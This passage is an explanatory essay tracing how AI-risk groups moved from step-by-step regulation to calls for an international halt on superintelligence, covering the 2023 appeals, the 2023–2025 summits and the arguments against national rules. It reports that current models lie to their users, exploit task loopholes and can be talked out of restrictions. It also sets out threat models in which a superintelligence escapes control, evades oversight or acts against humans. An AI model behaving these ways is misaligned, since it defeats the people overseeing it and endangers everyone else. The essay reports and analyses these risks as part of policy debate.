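# The turn from step-by-step AI regulation to calls for an international halt on superintelligence

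## What is a halt on superintelligence, and how does it differ from regulation or a pause?

A halt on superintelligence is a proposed stop to progress towards artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Ordinary AI regulation lets companies keep building more capable systems if they meet certain conditions, whereas a halt would forbid them to go past a certain point. Unlike a pause, a halt has no end date and would last until stated conditions hold, possibly for decades. In March 2023 the idea was the subject of one researcher's magazine essay. By late 2026 it was backed by a large public statement, a draft international agreement and a bill in the United States Congress.

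Three non-profits do much of the campaigning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 with the goal of speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years it turned to the problem of making such AI safe, and it now argues for stopping AI development until that problem is solved. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, says in *Our mission* that it aims to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. ControlAI, the youngest of the three, briefs lawmakers on extinction risk and lobbies for a global ban on superintelligence.

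### The terms, and the worry

No one has yet built a system that everyone would call superintelligent, and definitions differ on where superintelligence starts. The preamble to FLI's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft of a halt, sets about the same bar. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether states might favour a moratorium out of self-interest, considers only performance in economically relevant domains. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a 2026 bill by American lawmakers Sanders and Casar, sets the lowest bar, including any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks.

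Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a common usage in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) does nearly all mental work as well as a competent person, and superintelligence is whatever surpasses it. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence covers a system that only matches a competent person, but MIRI's does not. Scher and colleagues would still stop work before anyone builds such a system, because AGI that could automate AI research might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

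Signatories of a set of voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit defined a frontier model as one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions, some based on dangerous capabilities or computing power, and notes that some people dismiss the term as hype. Under the Seoul definition, a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next, which makes it harder to write a fixed limit into law.

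Lawmakers who want a fixed limit usually base it on training compute. Developers train a model by running data through it on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 4×10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, puts the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶, more than a hundred times as much. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

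Compute is an appealing measure because inspectors can count chips and operations before a model exists, whereas the model's abilities show only afterwards. But it is a rough proxy, since better training methods get the same capability from less compute, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. A modern model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of weights or more, which are set by training rather than written by engineers. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can adjust those weights by hand to give the model a particular goal. As evidence, they point out that users can talk today's models out of their restrictions, and that the models sometimes exploit loopholes in a task or lie to the people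 they work for. These failures are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but it is much harder to establish whether a superintelligence would fail in the same ways, and how badly.

The case for a halt starts from the risk that a system more capable than people, with goals that nobody had reliably set, might act against humans to keep them from building a competitor, or might destroy them as a side effect of pursuing something else. It could also escape control for good. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition of such cases from an international scientific report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". On this view, it makes little difference who builds the system. Any developer, careful or reckless, American or Chinese, would face the same unsolved problem, and the result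 would affect everyone else too.

### From voluntary promises to a permanent ban

People alarmed by AI have asked for many things short of a halt. The mildest is a voluntary commitment, such as the one leading developers made in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, and judged that most risk management remained voluntary. Some campaigners distrusted the approach from the start. ControlAI writes in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that it formed in October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, and fought such company policies because they let developers scale up without limits.

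Reporting and testing duties make parts of those promises compulsory. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Licensing is stricter because a developer needs permission first. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would require a company to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Such legal duties and licences are incremental regulation, meaning rules added step by step, usually by one country or state, while frontier development continues.

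The remaining demands are to stop something outright. FLI asked for a pause of at least six months in its 2023 open letter, and in its 2025 statement for a prohibition lasting until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Sanders–Casar bill also contains a ban on superintelligence with no such conditions, which Cappelletti (2026) describes as permanent in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

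| Demand and example | What stops | For how long | Where | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment (Seoul, 2024) | Nothing, unless a company judges its own model too risky | As long as the company chooses | Wherever the signatories work | The companies | The company's own decision |
| Reporting and testing duty (EU AI Act) | Normally nothing | Indefinitely | One jurisdiction | A regulator | A change in the law |
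| Licensing (approval step in the Sanders–Casar bill) | Each advanced system, until it has approval | Case by case | One country | A federal department | Approval |
| Pause (FLI letter, 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI labs | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act | The calendar |
| Conditional prohibition (FLI statement, 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
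| Permanent ban (Sanders–Casar bill) | Development and deployment of superintelligence | For good | United States, which would seek agreements abroad | A federal department | Only repeal |

A halt differs from a pause mainly in how it ends. When a pause runs out, training resumes unless somebody acts to extend it. Under a conditional prohibition, training stays illegal until somebody shows that the conditions hold, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build. MIRI (2024) admitted in an account of its strategy that regulators may find it hard to tell when it has become safe to go ahead. To avoid this problem, MIRI's Nate Soares proposed setting AI aside and working on enhancing human intelligence, where the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise.

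The same account shows why a halt and a permanent ban have different supporters. MIRI's staff would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, but they want to wait until people know how to make it safe.

A permanent ban in one country may also slow the world less than a short stop everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their draft therefore sets out how an international halt would be enforced, which FLI's statement does not. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it, relying centrally on verification (each side checking that the others comply).

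Proposals for a halt also differ in how much other AI they would allow. Scher and colleagues would keep current, safe applications available and restrict only large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence. On its website, MIRI calls for stopping AI development "altogether" until alignment is solved. ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited worldwide but does not support moratoriums on AI data centres, arguing that they do nothing about extinction risk. Opponents of a new data centre and supporters of a halt may attend the same protest while seeking different laws.

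### The three appeals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It reached the news on 29 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed.

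Much of the letter describes what should happen during those six months. Labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. Policymakers would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. FLI said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. The best-known early call to stop AI was therefore largely a call for incremental regulation, with a pause to allow time for it.

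No pause followed. Frontier training compute kept growing, and the largest run on Epoch AI's list belongs to xAI, which Musk founded the same year he signed the letter. Scher and colleagues cite Musk's explanation that the race would happen anyway. They see this as a collective action problem, in which a developer may fear where the race leads but gain nothing by dropping out alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the letter. In a TIME essay published the day it made the news, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but far too little for a problem of this size. He argued that the field had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He also saw no room for trial and error, since a failure with a superhuman system would leave nobody to learn from it.

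Yudkowsky instead proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

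That last passage drew most of the anger. Within days, Yudkowsky added notes saying that the essay proposed conventional strikes on a data centre, not nuclear ones, even if the country that owned it threatened nuclear retaliation. He accepted that most treaties bind only their signatories and that this one would be extraordinary, and he offered Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a partial precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. The essay set no condition for lifting the moratorium, but its argument implies that people would first have to learn to make such systems safe.

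The third appeal was a single sentence, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. It ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but contained no plan. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of guardrails, new institutions and cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but none of this was in the signed sentence. The Center later explained in a newsletter that it had wanted to establish a consensus about risk, while FLI's pause letter had demanded a specific policy.

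That probably explains who signed. A chief executive could sign the statement in May and keep training models in June without contradicting it. The statement is therefore strong evidence that leading developers took the danger seriously, or were willing to say they did, but it doesn't show that they would accept a halt. Researchers outside the companies were also worried, though less uniformly. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if someone builds AI that can outperform people at every task.

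These appeals changed the conversation more than they changed policy. According to MIRI, the TIME essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum on AI later that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. FLI was still asking for national rules. In October 2023, it joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter on AI licensing that proposed three policies for the United States.

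In 2023, according to MIRI's account the following January, its chief policy aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research, which had been its focus for most of its existence. Its leaders had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, and had found the public more receptive than they expected. If governments would not yet agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, dissented in a footnote. She expected more from technical work on safety standards and from persuading decision-makers inside the labs than from substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI rated efforts like its own "very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other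 plan it knew of looked worse.

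## Did the governments' retreat of 2025 cause the turn?

Most of the groups leading the campaign had asked for a halt, or something close to one, before governments lost much of their interest in safety rules in 2025. The reasons they gave were mainly about the technology and the companies building it. Both facts count against the common explanation that campaigners spent two years asking governments for safety rules, then gave up and demanded a ban when governments lost interest.

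### What governments had promised

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text with the European Union, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed problems of control among the possible causes. They promised to study the risks together, write national policies to match, and meet again in 2024, but they did not promise to limit anything. Each country could choose its own approach, though they recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" one.

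The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went further. On the first day, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, signed the voluntary commitments on severe risks. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

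On the second day, 27 countries and the EU made their own promise, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They would develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities posed a severe risk without added safeguards. For example, a model might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by means such as deceiving people or copying itself. The governments wanted proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in France. China joined the discussions but did not sign.

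Shared thresholds would have given governments a common standard for when to stop a particular model, the nearest they came to an international limit. At the time, several people who had warned of extinction from AI saw the Seoul summit as progress. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models until they could make them safe, and said regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, speaking as a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

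### The retreat

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traced the retreat through the G7, NATO, the Munich Security Conference and several national capitals. It was most visible in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, at what the French hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit. The Bletchley organisers had admitted 100 people. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *France's AI Action Summit* that the French invited more than 1,000, from over 100 countries, and announced more than €109 billion of investment. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had led on behalf of some 30 governments, got a side event. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction". Transformer also complained that the summit ignored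 the promises made in Seoul.

On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript. But he added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

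Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Only the American refusal fits the retreat, though commentators often cite both as proof of it. The United States reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment, while the United Kingdom objected that it did too little on "harder questions around national security". FLI had urged countries not to sign, because it found the text vague and unambitious. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford was glad that both countries stayed out. He objected that the declaration omitted the risks of misuse and loss of control that France had acknowledged at Bletchley.

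Britain's next step was also milder than it looked. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He also wrote that the country could not ignore risks "from the models themselves". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Kraus points out that in 2023 the British government had promised to study bias and misinformation, so some promised work was lost. But the institute kept most of the work that mattered to people worried mainly about extinction.

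The American institute, which had been part of an international network on AI safety, changed more. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models for dangers related to hacking and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, but it also had orders to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

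The main European measure dropped in the retreat was a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have helped people suing over harm from AI. The European Commission listed it for withdrawal on 11 February, the day of Vance's speech. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the proposal's prospects were already poor, so the shared date is weak evidence that Vance influenced the decision. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among member states. One committee of the European Parliament had called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

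The G7 leaders met in Canada in June and issued a statement on AI for prosperity. Kraus found no instances of the word "safety" in it. Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test for "self-replicating" models. On 23 July, the White House published its AI Action Plan. On its opening page, quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also discouraged federal spending in states with "burdensome AI regulations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025). Congress had just considered and dropped a proposal to block most state AI laws. Even Colorado's governor, who had signed one of the major state laws in 2024, supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

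Trump's return to office explains much of the governments' retreat, but Kraus shows that it began earlier. In 2022, France proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models. The French company Mistral then raised €105 million to build such models, and by late 2023 France had joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of these models should regulate themselves. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Fear of falling behind China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI made money also pushed governments toward weaker regulation.

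Some government efforts continued despite the retreat. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Several national institutes continued to test models together. Kraus judged in August 2025 that efforts like these were "increasingly the exception rather than the norm".

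### Who had already asked for a halt

Most of the main campaigning groups' demands for a halt date from before February 2025, and the groups do not mention what governments had done. Both facts are evidence against the retreat having caused the turn.

| Date | Who | What they asked for | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months | Labs were racing to build systems nobody could control |
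| March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI | An indefinite worldwide moratorium | Alignment was unsolved, and a first failure would be the last |
| November 2023 | Anthony Aguirre of FLI | No AGI or superintelligence | AI was beginning to match human abilities |
| January 2024 | MIRI | An international agreement to halt | Alignment research was too slow, and governments seemed readier to act |
| October 2024 | ControlAI | No superintelligence for 20 years | Developers were scaling up without limits |
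| *February 2025* | *Paris summit* | | |
| October 2025 | FLI | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Companies were racing against the public's wishes |

MIRI's shift is the hardest to explain by the governments' retreat, because MIRI adopted its new aim in 2023 and published its strategy 13 months before the Paris summit. In an April 2024 newsletter, Stewart wrote that the hope behind the strategy was for governments to agree to "hit the brakes on frontier AI development for a very long time". A month later, in a separate document on communications, MIRI said its objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

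MIRI had been pessimistic about alignment for several years by then. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and in late 2021 Yudkowsky called humanity's position "incredibly grim". But MIRI did not start campaigning for a halt in either year. It explained in January 2024 that its staff had still put more hope in a technical solution, because a halt had seemed so obviously difficult to agree on and enforce.

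The change in 2023 was partly technological. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of MIRI's staff had expected. Most of its researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The larger surprise was how seriously the public and politicians took the idea of extinction after ChatGPT. Yudkowsky's TIME essay led to questions at a White House press briefing.

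So MIRI began asking governments for a halt because governments seemed to be listening, which is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation. On MIRI's own reasoning, the retreat of 2025 should have made a halt look less promising, since only the reason for despair remained. MIRI kept the demand anyway, and its researchers published their draft agreement the same year. MIRI had allowed for unreceptive politicians from the beginning. In its January 2024 strategy, it suggested that early policy work might help later if a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed people.

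MIRI's strategy documents describe the opposite of a retreat by governments. This counts against even a weaker version of the causal claim, in which MIRI noticed the retreat early, though France's change of mind in late 2023 makes that version possible.

MIRI did already distrust ordinary lawmaking. It wrote in May 2024 that legislators work by trading concessions, and that most laws intended to keep humanity alive would end up as "ineffective compromises". Only politicians who understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill their own children would pass strong enough laws. MIRI therefore chose to be blunt, and ignored advice to build up credibility with milder requests. Many other groups were following that advice, it said, although in private many of their staff agreed with MIRI. Its complaint was about how legislatures normally behave, so it did not depend on any particular government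 losing interest. (Soares has since made a related argument about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.)

The "off-switch" that MIRI wanted from governments and AI labs in the meantime would include international controls on computing power that could halt any dangerous AI development, advance planning, and a quick procedure for using the controls. Companies could keep building until governments decided to stop them. A politician who doubted the danger could support the off-switch as insurance. But it would require most of the same preparation as a halt, because governments would have to track the chips and agree on the controls before deciding they needed them.

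MIRI did not drop incremental regulation completely, either. In 2024 it was setting up a technical governance team to look for weaknesses in companies' safety policies, suggest amendments and respond to consultations from the EU, the UN and the American standards agency NIST. The turn was a change in what MIRI thought could succeed, and some of its staff kept trying to improve measures they expected to fall short.

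ControlAI had opposed the companies' scaling policies since its founding, objecting both to what the labs were doing and to governments' willingness to endorse it. *A Narrow Path*, its October 2024 plan, called for measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The plan came out four months before the Paris summit, when the Seoul promises were still officially in force.

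### FLI's slower change

The claim that the retreat caused the turn fits FLI better, because FLI worked on ordinary regulation for longer and made its best-known demand for a prohibition after the retreat. After the pause letter of March 2023 failed to bring about a pause, Max Tegmark, an FLI co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to. He thought executives could not stop because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". FLI meanwhile worked on the EU's AI Act, testified to the US Congress and took part in the Senate's AI forums.

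But the idea of a prohibition predates the retreat. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argued that humanity should close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build powerful tools under human control instead. Aguirre first posted the essay in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, and revised it in March 2025. The original title was *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, so at least the central demand was not new in the later version, which could in principle have been a response to Paris.

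The most useful evidence is the podcaster Daniel Filan's interview with Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director. Filan (2025) published it on 9 February, the day before the Paris summit opened. Asked what FLI wanted, Aguirre listed a licensing system, a pause and a stop on superintelligence together.

Under the licensing system, a developer of frontier models would need an independent party to carry out or check its safety tests, and approval before releasing a model. Requirements would become stricter as systems became more powerful. Aguirre compared this to the rules for aircraft, cars and medicines, where companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. He also said that FLI still wanted a pause on AGI development until there was a better system for managing the risks. He said nobody should build superintelligence without something like a proof that it was safe, and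 that no such proof was possible yet.

Aguirre was not sure that controlling a superintelligence would ever be possible. If ten kindergartners bring in a corporate chief executive to help solve their problems, the children are not really in control, because the executive knows more than they do and is better at persuading people. Aguirre thought controlling a superintelligence might be impossible for the same reason. Since nobody knew whether it was, he wanted strong evidence of a solution before anyone went ahead.

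So FLI held its position on superintelligence before Vance spoke in Paris. Its emphasis had changed by October 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence* omits licensing and the general pause, which Aguirre had put first in February. The condition for going ahead also changed, from a purely technical proof that the system was safe to a broad scientific consensus on safety together with strong public support. Requiring public support gave ordinary people a say that they would not have had under the February condition.

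The timing of that change is consistent with the retreat having influenced it, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave other reasons. In its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Aguirre said that companies were racing towards AI "designed to replace people". He argued that this conflicted with what the public wanted, what scientists considered safe and what religious leaders felt was right. He complained that the companies had never asked humanity for permission. FLI released a survey of 2,000 American adults with the statement to show how people might have answered.

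These are public statements, and a campaign seeking signatures from both left and right has good reason to blame companies rather than the Trump administration. Frustration with governments may have played a larger part in private. But the Future of Life Institute had not given up on ordinary laws. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also reported on California's new AI safety law.

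### Individual signatories

It is harder to tell which well-known scientists changed their minds. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which attacks the October statement, names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among its signatories. Before the Paris summit, Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, saw a leaked draft of the summit's declaration and called its omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". This was one of the strongest recorded reactions to the retreat, but Russell had already signed the pause letter in 2023, almost two years earlier.

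Bengio had signed that letter too. In Seoul he supported voluntary promises backed by regulation, and in Paris he spent the summit at side events explaining the risks of frontier AI. By October 2025 he was supporting a conditional prohibition, a stronger demand than a six-month pause. His position therefore hardened while governments were backing away. Still, he had been willing to stop frontier development since 2023, and a signature on a shared text is weak evidence of the signer's motives.

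Hinton's change is clearer. He did not sign the pause letter, but he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later and the call for a prohibition in 2025. If the governments' retreat changed the mind of anyone prominent, he is a plausible candidate. But AI also became much more capable over those two and a half years, and the dates alone are not enough to tell whether the retreat or the progress in AI explains his change.

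### What Paris did change

The retreat had a more direct effect on the argument about methods. After the Paris summit, Transformer wrote that the age of "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments must end". It argued that countries left to themselves had put their own interests first, and that only meaningful international agreements could solve a problem of this kind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". People who had hoped that each summit would build on the last had now seen the process go backwards.

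This made voluntary promises look worse, but it did not by itself justify a halt. Governments could require testing by binding treaty, or set the shared thresholds promised in Seoul, and still let frontier development continue. Amodei wanted more urgency from governments while his own company kept building frontier models. The failure in Paris supports a prohibition only if one also believes that testing and thresholds would not be enough, as MIRI had argued a year earlier.

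The retreat may also have helped the campaigners find a larger audience. FLI collected more than 65,000 signatures for its October statement within weeks, about twice the total for the pause letter. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) noted that the industry had largely ignored that earlier letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presented the new statement as a continuation of the earlier open letters, while Mindplex called it "yet another well-intentioned but ultimately futile attempt" to stop technological progress. Both treated it as an old demand with new supporters. It is uncertain why those supporters joined, since better models and wider use of AI could have attracted them just as easily as disappointment with governments.

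Some critics of the Paris summit were more cautious. Wildeford wrote that week that many observers now considered AI safety obsolete, and that they were probably overreacting. The consensus about AI had changed every year since 2022, he wrote, and he expected it to change again in 2026. He compared the swings to the early reactions to COVID, when people first dismissed the threat and then predicted that society would never be the same.

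Wildeford also agreed with much of what Vance said, including that excessive regulation can do harm and that AI should be kept free of ideological bias. But he saw no solid evidence for Vance's confidence that AI would not replace workers. He also disputed the claim that safety rules mainly served big technology companies, saying that these companies generally lobbied against them. He wanted governments to set clear thresholds and press companies to meet them, and he hoped the next summit would do better.

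If he was right, Paris is poor evidence that national rules can never work, because a government that loses interest one year may regain it the next. American politics has since moved in the direction he expected, and further than he predicted. He thought opinion would settle between the extremes, but by 2026 two members of Congress were proposing a permanent ban.

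## Why do they think step-by-step national rules will fail, and are they right?

Campaigners for a halt make two arguments against relying on national rules, and both would apply even if governments were keen to regulate. The first is that such rules could not prevent a catastrophe, however well governments enforced them. This argument is strong if alignment is about as hard as MIRI believes, and much weaker if it is not. The second is that legislatures weaken strong proposals, while mild proposals lead lawmakers to think the danger is mild. The evidence for this is thin, and most of it comes from one California bill.

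### Would good rules be enough?

Advocates of a halt argue that national rules are not enough because a single developer anywhere could cause the catastrophe. A California or EU law does nothing to stop a company in a country without such a law, or a secret government project.

The same reasoning applies to countries. MIRI expects a halt by the United States alone to gain about six months. Scher and colleagues think a joint halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These are estimates of how long a lead would last. Nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence, as they admit, so the world might have more or less time than that.

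This is a stronger objection to a national ban than to ordinary regulation. A company that has to publish a safety plan or report an accident loses little time to its rivals, so such rules give China little advantage. For the same reason, they hardly slow the race.

MIRI also argues that no regulator can certify a system as aligned when nobody knows how to align it. FLI's Aguirre compared AI licensing to the rules for aircraft and medicines, but an aviation authority can rely on engineers who understand why wings fail. An AI regulator could require tests, but the results would show only how a model behaves in tests. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. If they are right, a regulator that granted a licence would be guessing that the model is safe in those situations.

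The remaining claim is that the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous. A law could allow training up to some level of ability and forbid it beyond that, which was the idea behind the shared thresholds that governments promised in Seoul. Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of such a line because a model might cross it unexpectedly. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next. A model that could automate AI research would be harder still to contain, because it might find training methods efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware.

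These claims rest on different premises, and an easier alignment problem would not affect them all equally.

| Claim | What has to be true | If alignment is easier than MIRI believes |
|---|---|---|
| One developer is enough | A careless developer can reach superintelligence, and nobody can contain the result | Mostly fails: even careless developers might get it right, or well-behaved systems might contain a bad one |
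| A country that stops alone gives up its lead | Rivals are close behind and keep going | Still true, and the country has less reason to stop |
| Regulators cannot certify alignment | No test can tell an aligned system from one that merely behaves well in tests | Fails if tests become reliable, but alignment could be easy to achieve and still hard to confirm |
| Nobody can predict dangerous abilities | Abilities arrive without enough warning, and the first bad surprise is irreversible | Prediction stays hard, but people can recover from a mistake |

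The most important premise is that the first serious failure would be irreversible. Even if alignment is difficult, regulators could learn from each accident and tighten the rules, as they do in aviation, as long as early failures are small and easy to see. Scher and colleagues don't expect this to last because, like Yudkowsky, they think the hardest problems will appear only when a failure would be final. Evidence from current models can't show whether they are right, because people have been able to recover from every failure so far.

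AI developers have their own reason to expect an easier problem, since they hope AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if the companies had a detailed plan and took far more care than they do now. But they argue that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it, so they call relying on this approach "an irresponsible gamble". If it did succeed, regulators could get the tests they now lack, and MIRI's claim about certification might be the first of its claims to prove wrong.

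Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a good reason to want much more than reporting requirements, but not a reason to reject them. With about eight billion people alive, a law that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation. However, nobody can show that a particular law would have even that much effect.

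They add that a halt would give governments time to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly. National rules look more promising for some of these problems, because governments already have laws about unemployment and crime and can improve them without knowing how to align a superintelligence.

MIRI is right that no national law can keep people in other countries from building superintelligence, however easy alignment is. The difficulty of alignment determines whether superintelligence built abroad would be a disaster, and therefore whether good national rules would partly succeed or give almost no protection.

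### The California bill

The persuasion argument is mostly about SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, Wiener said he probably wouldn't have proposed the bill if Congress had acted, but that Congress was paralysed.

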